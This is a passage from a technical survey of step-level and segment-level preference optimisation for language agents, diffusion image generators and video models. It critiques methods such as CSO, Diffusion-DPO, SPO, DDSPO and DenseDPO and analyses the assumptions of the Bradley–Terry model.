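They attribute the poor results for unequal lengths to the leftover $\log Z$ and take them as support for their theory. However, if every pair compares three turns with one, the leftover term is the same in every pair, so omitting it changes the size of the updates but not their direction. The collapses happened only when the rejected segment was longer, so a likelier cause is that training lowered the probability of more text than it raised. Training on dialogues that run to the end worked reasonably well even though their lengths are also unequal, as the derivation from soft values would suggest.

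GPT-4o chose a length of 3 for nine in ten segments, yet its choices beat a fixed length of 3 by 0.16 points on the goal score. Either the few other segments matter a lot or differences of this size are partly chance. Each result comes from a single test run, although Ma and colleagues report that the scores are stable.

In this study, GPT-4o finds the faulty turn, selects the segment, plays the partner in part of the training data and rates the final agents. Three of the researchers checked 40 pairs and on average judged GPT-4o's choice of turn correct in 27.3, ambiguous in 10.7 and wrong in 2.0. For segments, the figures were 25.0, 13.3 and 1.7. The check suggests few outright errors, but it can't rule out that the agent learned to produce whatever GPT-4o rates highly. ETO and DMPO also train on pairs ranked by GPT-4o's ratings, so the comparison with them is more reliable than the claim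 that a small model has better social skills than GPT-4o.

### Critical steps for agents

Agents that search the web or use tools are easier to evaluate than social agents, because a program or a judge can compare their final answer with a known one. In *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use this comparison to find the steps worth training on. They resume from a chosen point, as Yu and colleagues do with critical steps in mathematics, but they choose that point only from failed runs.

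CSO begins with the failures of CK-Pro-8B, an 8-billion-parameter agent. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five other actions and scores all six from 0 to 1. A step is a candidate if the agent's action scores below 0.45 and an alternative scores above 0.65. The researchers insert the alternative and let the small agent finish the task by itself. If the answer is right, the alternative and the original action form a pair with a shared history. Ordinary DPO then trains on these single actions, so differences in run length don't matter.

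They tested the agent on 103 text-only questions from GAIA, which require several steps and tools, and on 100 search tasks from XBench-DeepSearch:

| Training | GAIA (%) | XBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 35.9 | 23.0 |
| ETO | 38.9 | 22.0 |
| Step-DPO on every scored step | 38.9 | 25.0 |
| IPR | 44.6 | 24.0 |
| CSO | 49.5 | 29.0 |

IPR compares steps from successful runs with the corresponding steps of failed ones. CSO answers about five more questions correctly than IPR on each test, averaged over three runs. Li and colleagues also repeated the training for several rounds and tested the agents on GAIA's easiest questions. ETO improved at first but scored below the fine-tuned agent by the third round, while CSO kept its gains. They attribute ETO's decline to the way it penalises every action in a failed run, including the good ones.

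Checking the alternatives mattered more than scoring them. Training on 4,126 unchecked pairs reached 43.6% on GAIA, while training on the 671 pairs that passed the check reached 49.5%. Checking every alternative without scoring any gave 48.5% from 1,967 pairs. The paper says that CSO supervises only 16% of the steps in a run, but that figure matches 671 divided by 4,126, the share of candidate pairs that passed the check.

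One successful continuation shows that the agent can succeed after the new action, but not that the action caused the success, because search results and the agent's later choices also vary. If the original action and all five alternatives each led to success 30% of the time, at least one alternative would still pass the check 83% of the time. The scores make such cases less common by excluding alternatives that look no better than the original. Continuing several times from the original action as well would measure the difference directly, but it would take more runs.

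Some of the gain also comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's knowledge. When the preferred actions came from the small agent itself, GAIA accuracy was 42.7%. Lai and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where a model learned slightly more from its own steps than from GPT-4's. SDPO also did better with the agent's own dialogues than with GPT-4-turbo's. CSO may be able to use a stronger model's actions because it keeps only those from which the small agent can finish the task.

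## Denoising steps and stretches of video

Image and video generators also work in steps, but each step changes the whole output instead of adding to it. A diffusion model starts with pure noise, $x_T$, and removes it gradually to produce the finished image, $x_0$. At each step, a neural network predicts the noise in the current image $x_t$, and the model uses that prediction to draw a slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution. The probability of one step, $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$ for a prompt $c$, is easy to compute. The probability of the finished image is intractable because it requires adding up the probabilities of the countless sequences of noisy images that could lead to it. A language model has only one way to write a given sequence of tokens, so its log-ratios don't require this sum.

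### Diffusion-DPO

Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to these models in 2023. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, compares denoising paths $x_{0:T}$, where a path is a finished image together with all the noisy images before it. Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, set out the derivation, which gives each path a reward and applies DPO's closed-form optimum to paths instead of images. For a preferred image $x_0^w$ and a rejected one $x_0^l$, the loss is

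$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}^w \mid c)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}^l \mid c)}\Big]\Big),$$

where the average is over the paths by which the model could have reached each image.

In principle, switching to paths changes the optimal distribution of images very little. If the reward depends only on the finished image, the optimal model multiplies the probability of every path to that image by the same factor, so images appear in the same proportions as under ordinary DPO. This assumes that the model can also change its starting noise. It can't, but the starting noise has little influence on the finished image when every step adds fresh randomness.

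The probability of a path is a product of step probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum over the $T$ steps, or $T$ times their average:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t,c)} = T\;\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t,c)}\Big].$$

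$T$ is often 1,000, so evaluating every step for every pair would be very slow. Diffusion-DPO picks one step at random and multiplies its log-ratio by $T$ to estimate the sum over all steps, which is why $T$ multiplies β in the loss.

The dataset contains only finished images, and we can't practically sample the paths that the policy would have taken to reach them. Diffusion-DPO therefore starts from the finished image and adds noise to it, $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random and $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the noise level. This is the forward process, which diffusion models learn to reverse.

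The average over steps is still inside the function $-\log\sigma$, where a single random step would give a biased estimate. Write $d_t$ for the preferred image's log-ratio at step $t$ minus the rejected image's. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, moving the average outside can only increase the loss (Jensen's inequality):

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta T\,\mathbb{E}_t[d_t]\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_t\big[-\log\sigma(\beta T d_t)\big].$$

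Diffusion-DPO minimises the right-hand side. The two sides are equal when every step contributes the same amount, but can otherwise differ widely. Suppose two steps have $\beta d_t$ values of 3 and −1. The total is 2, so the left-hand side is 0.127, while the right-hand side is the average of $-\log\sigma(6)$ and $-\log\sigma(-2)$, which is 1.065. If both values were 1, both sides would be 0.127. Training on the bound therefore favours spreading the margin evenly over the steps, although the optimal policy may distribute it unevenly.

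Finally, each step's distribution is normal, with a mean that depends on the predicted noise. Averaging the step's log-ratio over the possible values of $x_{t-1}$ turns it into a difference between two squared errors. Let

$$D(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

be the policy's error in predicting the added noise minus the reference model's error. The loss becomes

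$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega_t\big[D(x^w)-D(x^l)\big]\Big)\Big],$$

where $\omega_t$ is a weight that depends on the noise level. In practice, developers use the same weight at every level and combine $T$, the weight and β into one constant, which they also call β.

Suppose this constant is 500 and the reference model's error is 0.500 on both noisy images. If the policy's error is 0.498 on the preferred image and 0.501 on the rejected one, the input to σ is 500 × 0.003 = 1.5 and the loss is 0.201. The loss would also be 0.201 if the errors were 0.501 and 0.504, so here too DPO's margin lets the policy lower the loss while getting worse at denoising both images.

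### How far the surrogate is from the margin

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (Okabe, Kishida and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of using denoising errors in place of the log-ratio. The result is an upper bound on the loss, not a bound on the margin. It is also random, because it depends on the sampled time step and noise. Third, the error for the atoms' positions has no meaningful absolute scale, a problem specific to crystals, which the paper's model generates instead of images.

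They measured the effect by estimating how many labels in a dataset were wrong. They took 2,714 pairs of crystals labelled by a formula, reversed a known share of the labels, and ran the same estimator with two different margins:

| Labels reversed (%) | Estimate from exact margin (%) | Estimate from denoising errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 25.0 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 31.1 |
| 20 | 27.8 | 38.3 |

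When no labels were reversed, the estimator using the denoising-error margin still gave 193 pairs a probability above 95% of having a reversed label. With the exact margin, it gave no pair a probability above 50%. A likely cause is that random variation sometimes gives the denoising-error margin the wrong sign, which looks the same as a reversed label.

This test is demanding because it relies on the margin of each individual pair. Training averages over many pairs and many draws of noise, so a generator can improve even if its individual margins are unreliable. Okabe and colleagues obtain the exact margin, but only by training a separate reward network, which DPO was designed to avoid, and leaving the generator frozen. To generate a crystal, they draw 32 candidates at every denoising step and choose among them using a learned estimate of the final reward.

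### The final label at every step

D3PO, also from 2023, uses the denoising steps that the model took to generate each image. A person compares two finished images, and the method copies the resulting label to every step that produced them. The loss for step $t$ is $-\log\sigma(\beta d_t)$, with $d_t$ computed from the recorded noisy images. Each step has a normal distribution, so its log-ratio can be computed exactly, without a denoising-error surrogate.

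D3PO's loss is autoregressive DPO with denoising steps as the pieces. Diffusion-DPO also applies the final label to one step at a time once the average over steps is moved outside the log-sigmoid, but it multiplies each step's margin by the number of steps, $T$, which changes how long training continues. If a large margin is spread evenly over the steps, this factor makes the updates shrink as they would in DPO on a whole output, while D3PO's updates stay almost at full strength, like those of autoregressive DPO. At the start of training, the D3PO and Diffusion-DPO losses have the same gradient if they use the same noisy images and D3PO's loss is summed over the steps.

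Copied labels are often wrong about individual steps. If an image with a good composition loses because of a deformed hand, the early steps that set the composition count as losses too. These errors partly average out over many pairs. In the tree with first steps A and B, suppose the reference model completes one answer from each and the labels follow Bradley–Terry with correctness as the score. A then gets the winning label 62% of the time, close to the 59% that leads to the optimal policy at β = 0.5.

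Averaging doesn't solve the problem at later steps because the two paths have reached different noisy images. A noisy image acts like a text prefix, so the soft values of the two starting images don't cancel, just as they don't for pieces of text that follow different prefixes.

### Candidates from one noisy image

Step-aware Preference Optimization (SPO, 2024) avoids this difference by comparing steps from the same noisy image, much as Step-DPO compares reasoning steps after the same prefix. The model draws several candidates for $x_{t-1}$ from one $x_t$, and a reward model that can judge noisy images selects a better and a worse one. The loss is

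$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^w \mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}^w \mid x_t,c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^l \mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}^l \mid x_t,c)}\Big)\Big].$$

As in Step-DPO, the normalising constant cancels, but the labels must reflect each candidate's soft value, which here means how good its finished image is likely to be.

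The reward model learns from noised versions of finished images, using preferences between the finished images. Many images can look alike once noise is added, so the model has to average over how they turned out, as Full-Step-DPO's scoring model does when it learns from final-answer labels. Its scores should therefore partly reflect what a noisy image is likely to become, which is the kind of information this loss needs.

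Kim and colleagues argue that a judge trained on artificially noised images may be unreliable on images from the model's own denoising steps. They also say SPO mainly improves texture, lighting and colour and does little to make an image match its prompt. This is plausible because two candidates from one noisy image can differ only in what that image has not yet determined. SPO also needs randomness at each step to produce different candidates, so it is hard to use with generators that denoise deterministically.

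### Two policies as the source of the label

In Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization (DDSPO), Kim and colleagues use two denoising policies, one preferred and one not, to supply a target at every step. The loss has the same form as Diffusion-DPO's, but the noise predictions of these policies, $\epsilon_\star^w$ and $\epsilon_\star^l$, replace the noise that was actually added. The error difference for the preferred image, for example, becomes

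$$D_\star(x^w) = \|\epsilon_\star^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon_\star^w - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w,t,c)\|^2.$$

Training makes the policy's predictions more like the preferred policy's on one noisy image and less like the other policy's on the second.

One way to obtain the two policies is to fine-tune a copy of the generator on preferred images and another on rejected images. Kim and colleagues describe the resulting targets as supervision of the actual denoising process, in contrast to Diffusion-DPO's dependence on finished images. But for any predictions $a$ and $b$,

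$$\|\epsilon-a\|^2-\|\epsilon-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2-\|b\|^2-2\,\epsilon\cdot(a-b),$$

so the difference depends on the target ε only through a linear term. A model that predicts noise perfectly for preferred images outputs the average noise among the preferred images that could have produced $x_t$. Using this average as the target gives the average of Diffusion-DPO's error differences. DDSPO therefore uses the same preference information with less random variation, which is a real advantage, but it has no new labels for individual steps.

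The noisy images still come from the forward process, though this may do little harm. If the reference model were perfect and had generated the images in the dataset, adding noise to an image would produce the same distribution of paths as the model's own denoising. The optimal policy would preserve this match, because it changes how often each image appears but not the distribution of paths leading to it. The forward process is an approximation when the reference model is imperfect, when the images come from elsewhere, or when the policy is partway through training.

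The derivation of DDSPO also treats the normalising constant as a function of the prompt alone. For a denoising step, the constant also depends on the noisy image, so it doesn't cancel between steps from different images.

### Preferences without labels

The other way to obtain the two policies needs no preference labels or extra training. The preferred policy is the reference model with the original prompt $c$, and the dispreferred policy is the same model with a damaged prompt $c^-$. To make images match their prompts better, Kim and colleagues created the damaged prompts by randomly removing 40% to 70% of the tokens from each of 200,000 prompts.

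In this version, the preferred target is the reference model's own prediction, so the preferred half of the loss only discourages the policy from moving away from it. The improvement comes from the other half, which pushes the policy's prediction away from the one for the damaged prompt. At the start of training, it pushes in the direction $\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c^-)$. Image generators commonly use a similar difference in classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the effect of a prompt by moving away from the prediction made without the prompt.

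Kim and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several losses on the same generated pairs. GenEval and T2I-CompBench measure how well images match their prompts. FID measures how far the generated images as a group are from real ones, so lower is better.

| Training | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.425 | 0.315 | 13.05 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.484 | 0.372 | 18.02 |
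| DDSPO | 0.505 | 0.382 | 16.39 |

Diffusion-DPO achieved about three-quarters of DDSPO's gain on GenEval, so most of the benefit came from the pairs of prompts rather than from the new targets. Both methods made FID worse, DDSPO less so. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the change to a mismatch between the training prompts and the test's real images. Another possible cause is that training pushes predictions away from the damaged prompt without a clear stopping point. In a two-dimensional toy example, DDSPO separated overlapping groups of points better than Diffusion-DPO, but it also shifted their centres away from their correct positions.

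The damaged prompts mattered more than the images made from them. When the researchers reused images from unrelated prompts as the rejected images but kept damaged prompts for the targets, GenEval fell to 0.489 and T2I-CompBench rose slightly to 0.384. DDSPO also improved newer generators, although the stronger ones gained less. GenEval rose from 0.523 to 0.605 for SDXL and from 0.712 to 0.738 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

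For visual appeal, the study compares DDSPO with SPO directly. PickScore and HPSv2 are models trained to predict which images people prefer, and Pick-a-Pic is a dataset of human choices:

| Training | Preference data | SD 1.5, HPSv2 | SD 1.5, PickScore | SDXL, HPSv2 | SDXL, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.95 | 21.14 | 27.89 | 22.27 |
| Diffusion-DPO | Pick-a-Pic | 27.25 | 21.34 | 28.55 | 22.61 |
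| SPO | Pick-a-Pic | 27.50 | 21.41 | 29.21 | 23.11 |
| DDSPO, fine-tuned policies | Pick-a-Pic | 27.60 | 21.50 | 29.09 | 22.71 |
| DDSPO, damaged prompts | None | 27.46 | 21.35 | 28.78 | 22.70 |

SPO did best on SDXL, where its gain in PickScore was nearly twice that of either version of DDSPO. This result is more convincing because it comes from a paper on a rival method. However, PickScore and SPO's judge were both trained on Pick-a-Pic, so SPO may have learned to match the metric as well as people's preferences. DDSPO led slightly on the smaller model. One version of DDSPO used damaged prompts, which a language model had rewritten to produce less attractive images. This version outscored Diffusion-DPO on all four measures without any human choices in its training pairs.

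### Generators with almost no steps

Some newer generators produce an image in one or a few steps. They are faster than diffusion models, but many provide neither the probability of an image nor a path of steps with known probabilities, so none of these losses applies directly. *FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) returns to comparing whole images and uses the generator's speed to estimate their probabilities.

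For each prompt, FestDPO generates a batch of images from the policy and another from the reference model, using the same random inputs for both. It estimates the probability density at the preferred image from how many generated images are close to it:

$$\hat\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} k_h(y, y'_n),$$

where $k_h$ is a bell-shaped function of width $h$ that gives more weight to nearby images. These estimates then replace the probabilities in the ordinary DPO loss. If we simply count an image as near or far, and 3 of the policy's 100 images are near the preferred one compared with 1 of the reference model's, the estimated log-ratio is log 3, or about 1.1.

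Lee and colleagues prove that the loss approaches DPO's as the number of samples grows, if the width shrinks slowly enough for many samples to remain nearby. This guarantee is of little practical use for images. In a space with 100 dimensions, halving the width requires about $2^{100}$ times as many samples to keep the same number nearby. FestDPO therefore measures distance between features that a pretrained network extracts from the images, which works well if those features capture what people care about.

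In a one-dimensional test, four kinds of few-step generator came very close to the target distribution, with a KL divergence of about 0.003. Lee and colleagues also report higher win rates and human ratings than rival methods for two fast versions of SDXL. The image results are better evidence for practical use because estimating a density in one dimension is easy.

### Cutting the finished video

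Generating a video involves both denoising time, which runs from noise to the finished video, and video time, which runs from the first frame to the last. A diffusion model typically denoises all the frames of a short clip together, so each denoising step changes every second of the clip. Comparing denoising steps would show when the model made a mistake during generation. In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) instead cut finished videos into one-second segments and ask people which version of each segment is better.

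They began with the problem that training on ordinary preference data for videos teaches the generator to avoid movement. Current generators make clean videos of slow motion but often produce deformed limbs or flicker when there is a lot of movement. If two videos start from independent noise, one may be almost still and the other lively but flawed, and people tend to choose the still one.

To remove this bias, Wu and colleagues make both videos from the same real one. They mix the real video $x$ with two different samples of noise,

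$$x_n^0 = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon^0, \qquad x_n^1 = (1-\eta)\,x + \eta\,\epsilon^1,$$

and let the model denoise each mixture. The noise level η lies between 0.65 and 0.8, so at least a fifth of the mixture is the real video. The early denoising steps largely determine the overall movement, and starting partway through skips most of them. The two results therefore move in the same way but differ in details, such as whether a hand looks right. This also saves some computation.

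Because the videos are aligned, the third second of one corresponds to the third second of the other. A dancer's arm is in roughly the same position in both, so the labeller only has to judge how well the model drew it. If the videos were generated independently, the dancer might be turning in one and standing still in the other.

### One loss, several labels

Let $l_f$ be +1 if the first video is better in segment $f$ and −1 if the second is better, and let $s_f(x)$ be the policy's prediction error over that segment's frames minus the reference model's. The loss is

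$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DenseDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\sum_{f=1}^{F} l_f\big[s_f(x^0)-s_f(x^1)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

If every segment has the same label, this is the ordinary loss for whole videos. When the labels differ, we can read the loss as comparing two spliced videos, one made from the better version of each second and the other from the worse. Nobody generates or watches these spliced videos, and the model denoises each segment as part of its original video.

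In over 60% of the pairs, each video won at least one segment. Suppose video A is better for two seconds, video B is better for one, and they tie for the other two. A single label for the whole pair would favour A and make the model more likely to reproduce A's bad second along with its good ones. DenseDPO favours B for that second and ignores the ties.

The model doesn't finish one second of video before starting the next, so a segment has no prefix, and the derivations for tokens and reasoning steps don't carry over. The sum over segments is possible because squared error adds up over frames, not because the probability of a video is a product over its seconds. Judging segments separately can therefore miss faults that appear only across a boundary. If a character's shirt changes colour between seconds two and three, each second can look fine by itself.

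### More motion from fewer videos

Wu and colleagues compared three methods on a generator of five-second videos. Ordinary DPO used 30,000 pairs generated from independent noise, and StructuralDPO used 30,000 aligned pairs. Each set left about 10,000 pairs after the researchers removed ties. DenseDPO used 10,000 of the aligned pairs with labels for each second, and more than 80% of these had at least one segment that was not a tie. These are the scores from VisionReward, an automatic judge of videos, on 128 prompts that require difficult movement:

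| Training | Text alignment | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.636 | 0.535 |
| StructuralDPO | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| DenseDPO | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |

Ordinary DPO improved everything except motion, which fell sharply. Aligned pairs recovered about four-fifths of the lost motion but lost some quality. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss of quality to the similarity of the two videos in each pair, which makes the data less varied and can drive the model away from realistic videos. Labels for each second restored the quality and the rest of the motion. On a second set of 419 prompts, the original model scored 83.7 on a different measure of motion, compared with 72.6 after ordinary DPO and 84.7 after DenseDPO. Human raters also saw more motion in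 DenseDPO's videos than in ordinary DPO's and rated the two about equally in other respects.

DenseDPO needed a third as many videos, but labelling each second of its 10,000 pairs took about as much human time as giving one label to each of 30,000 pairs. The saving comes from generating fewer videos and getting more information from each one.

The researchers tested whether the gain came from people judging short segments more carefully. They combined each pair's segment labels into one by majority vote and trained StructuralDPO on these combined labels. Visual quality was 0.342, almost the same as with whole-video labels, so the gain came from keeping the segment labels separate.

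They also varied the number and accuracy of the labels. Doubling the number raised visual quality to 0.395, and halving it lowered quality to 0.305. Randomly reversing 20% of the labels gave 0.368, and reversing 40% gave 0.250. Wu and colleagues suggest that accuracy may matter more than quantity, because reversing 40% lowered quality more than removing half. But with 40% reversed, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only 20% of the total. That leaves much less useful information than removing half the labels does, so the comparison can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of quantity.

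### Automatic labels for each second

Aligned segments also make the task easier for automatic labellers. Wu and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to judge videos, along with o3, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They measured how often each agreed with human choices:

| Labeller | One-second segments (%) | Five-second videos (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 61.2 | 51.2 |
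| LiFT | 65.0 | 55.5 |
| VideoReward | 71.9 | 59.7 |
| VisionReward | 72.5 | 62.1 |
| o3 | 70.0 | 53.5 |
| o3, majority vote over segments | 70.0 | 70.6 |

On whole videos, o3 was barely better than chance. Judging one second at a time and taking a vote raised its agreement to 70.6%, higher than that of any specialised model shown the whole video. But two of those models, VideoReward and VisionReward, did slightly better than o3 on short segments, so they might also have improved with a vote.

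DenseDPO trained on o3's segment labels scored 0.368 for visual quality and 0.672 for motion, close to its 0.376 and 0.680 with human labels. StructuralDPO trained on VisionReward's whole-video labels scored 0.347 and 0.622, even though VisionReward also produced the scores. This comparison changes both the labeller and the type of label. Training DenseDPO on VisionReward's segment labels would show how much o3 contributed.

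The automatic labels also covered 55,000 pairs of videos, but the result was no better than with 10,000 human-labelled pairs in which the researchers had reversed 20% of the labels at random. If o3's disagreements with people were equally random, the extra videos should have more than made up for them. Probably o3 makes some of the same mistakes repeatedly, and more videos would not correct those.

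## What the Bradley–Terry model assumes about step labels

Nearly all the losses so far use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which an item whose score is higher by $d$ wins with probability $\sigma(d)$. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, work out how labellers would have to behave for this to hold. They assume that each item has a fixed score, and that a labeller misjudges both scores and picks the item that looks better. If the difference between the two errors follows the standard logistic distribution, independently for every comparison, the labeller picks the higher-scoring item with probability $\sigma(d)$.

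For step labels, an item is a step together with its prefix, and the formula rests on five assumptions:

- Every item has one score.
- Only the difference between two scores matters.
- The errors are logistic and equally large for every pair.
- The labels are independent.
- All labellers share one scale.

The first assumption is doubtful when the judge is a language model that reasons before scoring, because it may score the same step differently each time. In *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, Feng, He and colleagues (2026) average over the reasoning and use the logarithm of the average probability that the judge calls the response good as the score. Most step methods sample a single judgement instead.

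### Comparing three steps

Three items are enough to test whether any set of scores can fit the observed preferences. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, each has odds of 7 to 3. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply, so A must beat C with odds of 49 to 9, or 84.5% of the time. Equivalently, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons must add up to zero.

The check is a weak test of the exact shape of the errors. Thurstone's 1927 model, which assumes normally distributed errors, predicts that A should beat C 85.3% of the time, and distinguishing that from Bradley–Terry's 84.5% would take a great many labels. The two models differ more when comparisons are lopsided. If A beats B and B beats C 95% of the time, C should beat A about once in 362 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and once in 2,000 under Thurstone's model.

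Most step datasets can't fail the check because they never compare three items. Step-DPO has one pair for each prefix, so some set of scores always fits. Sun and colleagues contrast this kind of data with a public chatbot ranking, which has 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. A network can partly make up for sparse comparisons by giving similar items similar scores. Sun and colleagues prove that the network's score differences approach the true ones as the data grow, if the formula holds and the true scores vary smoothly.

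### Rollout counts fit the formula with the wrong score

Suppose a program runs one rollout from each of two steps, prefers the step whose rollout succeeds and discards ties. If the true success rates are $p$ for A and $q$ for B, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+q(1-p)} = \sigma\Big(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\Big).$$

These labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with the log-odds of success as the score, so they pass the consistency check, but they can still lead to the wrong policy. In the tree with first steps A and B, the success rates are 0.8 and 0.3, so the program marks A as preferred in 90% of the pairs it keeps. To learn the optimal policy at β = 0.5, DPO would need labels that mark A as preferred 59% of the time. With the program's labels, it would give A a probability of 0.989 instead of 0.677.

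Whether the assumption about differences holds also depends on which score we use. Steps that succeed 10% and 1% of the time differ by nine percentage points, as do steps that succeed 60% and 51% of the time. The program prefers the better step 92% of the time in the first pair and 59% of the time in the second. The difference in success rate therefore doesn't determine how often the better step is preferred, although the theorem behind GPO assumes that it does.

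With four rollouts per step, the Bradley–Terry formula is no longer exact but stays close. If a third step has a success rate of 0.55, its comparisons with A and B imply that A should beat B 96.4% of the time, and the true figure is 97.1%. With more rollouts, the true figure rises towards 100%. The number of rollouts is chosen based on how much compute it takes, but it also changes how strongly the labels favour A and so how far the policy moves.

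### Uneven noise and repeated errors

People also find some steps harder to judge than others. For example, a pair of steps in simple arithmetic and a pair in a difficult proof might both have a score difference of 2. If the errors are twice as large for the proof, labellers prefer the better step 88% of the time in the arithmetic pair and 73% in the proof pair. DPO fits the proof pair as a difference of 1, so it changes the policy less for that pair than the objective requires.

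Steps that continue the same prefix are often nearly equally good, which makes their labels less reliable. Sun and colleagues assume that responses' scores are normally distributed and calculate how often labellers pick the better of two. The rate is 67.5% if the spread of the scores equals the scale of the labellers' errors, and 84.3% if the variance of the scores is ten times as large. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more. This works for a separate reward model but not for DPO, where the normalising constants would no longer cancel.

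The assumption that labels are independent is most clearly violated when a method copies one label to many pieces, as autoregressive DPO and D3PO do. With unlimited data the copying wouldn't change the optimum, which depends only on how often each item wins, but with limited data it makes chance patterns look better supported than they are. A judge that repeats its mistakes, as o3 probably did with video segments, is more harmful than copied labels.

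### Labellers who disagree

Pooling labels can break the formula even when it describes every labeller perfectly. Suppose one labeller prefers A to B and B to C 90% of the time, and so A to C 98.8% of the time, while a second labeller guesses at random. If each supplies half the labels for each pair, A is preferred to B in 70% of the pooled labels, and B to C in 70%. The formula then requires A to be preferred to C in 84.5%, but the actual figure is only 74.4%.

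Labellers with different priorities can also produce a cycle. If one ranks three steps A > B > C, another B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then two of the three labellers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A single labeller can produce the same cycle by comparing steps on correctness, clarity and usefulness and picking whichever is better on two of the three.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this cycle to split a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 log 2 instead of zero, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons. They call the resulting loss the agreement cost. The other part, the embedding loss, arises when the model represents different items identically. If it does this with A and C, it has to predict an even split between them, although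 two-thirds of labellers prefer C. A more detailed representation reduces this loss but exposes more of the cycles.

They measured the embedding loss and the agreement cost on joke ratings, sushi rankings and preferences between chatbot replies. For both reward models and DPO, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation became more detailed. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. People may well agree more about whether a line of algebra is right than about jokes, but the comparison with jokes seems reasonable for the vividness of a subtitle or the tone of a conversational turn.

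### What training learns when no score fits

A failed consistency check doesn't stop training. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that DPO still has the same optimum as RLHF with a reward model fitted to the same labels, as long as a best-fitting set of finite scores exists. Writing $p_{ij}$ for how often item $i$ beats item $j$, and setting the derivative of the loss to zero when all pairs are equally common, gives

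$$\sum_{j} p_{ij} = \sum_{j} \sigma(r_i - r_j) \quad \text{for every item } i.$$

The scores reproduce each item's average win rate, but not necessarily its result against any particular item. In the cycle, every item wins half its comparisons on average, so all the scores are equal and the policy stays the same as the reference policy.

This casts doubt on the paper's explanation of one experiment, in which four options have partly cyclic preferences. The fourth option beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first wins about half its comparisons overall but beats the second 99% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice of the first option at β = 0.1 to that 99% win rate. By the equation above, DPO's exact optimum favours the fourth option if all pairs are equally common, so uneven sampling or incomplete training is a likelier cause.

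Uneven sampling of pairs matters a great deal when no set of scores fits all the preferences. Suppose the labellers in the cycle compare only A with B and B with C. Scores that fall by log 2 from A to B and again from B to C fit these labels perfectly, but they imply that people prefer A to C 80% of the time, when two-thirds of the labellers prefer C. Step methods choose their pairs by search, score gap or the position of the first error, so they risk this error whenever their labellers disagree in this way.

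Which pairs are labelled can matter even when the Bradley–Terry model is true. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, consider a policy that can't set every probability freely. It chooses among three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a single parameter θ makes their probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising θ therefore makes the first response more likely and the second, which has the highest reward, less likely. If nearly all the labels compare the first response with the third, DPO raises θ to fit them. With only those comparisons and β = 10, θ rises from 0 to 0.1 and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.968, however many labels there are.

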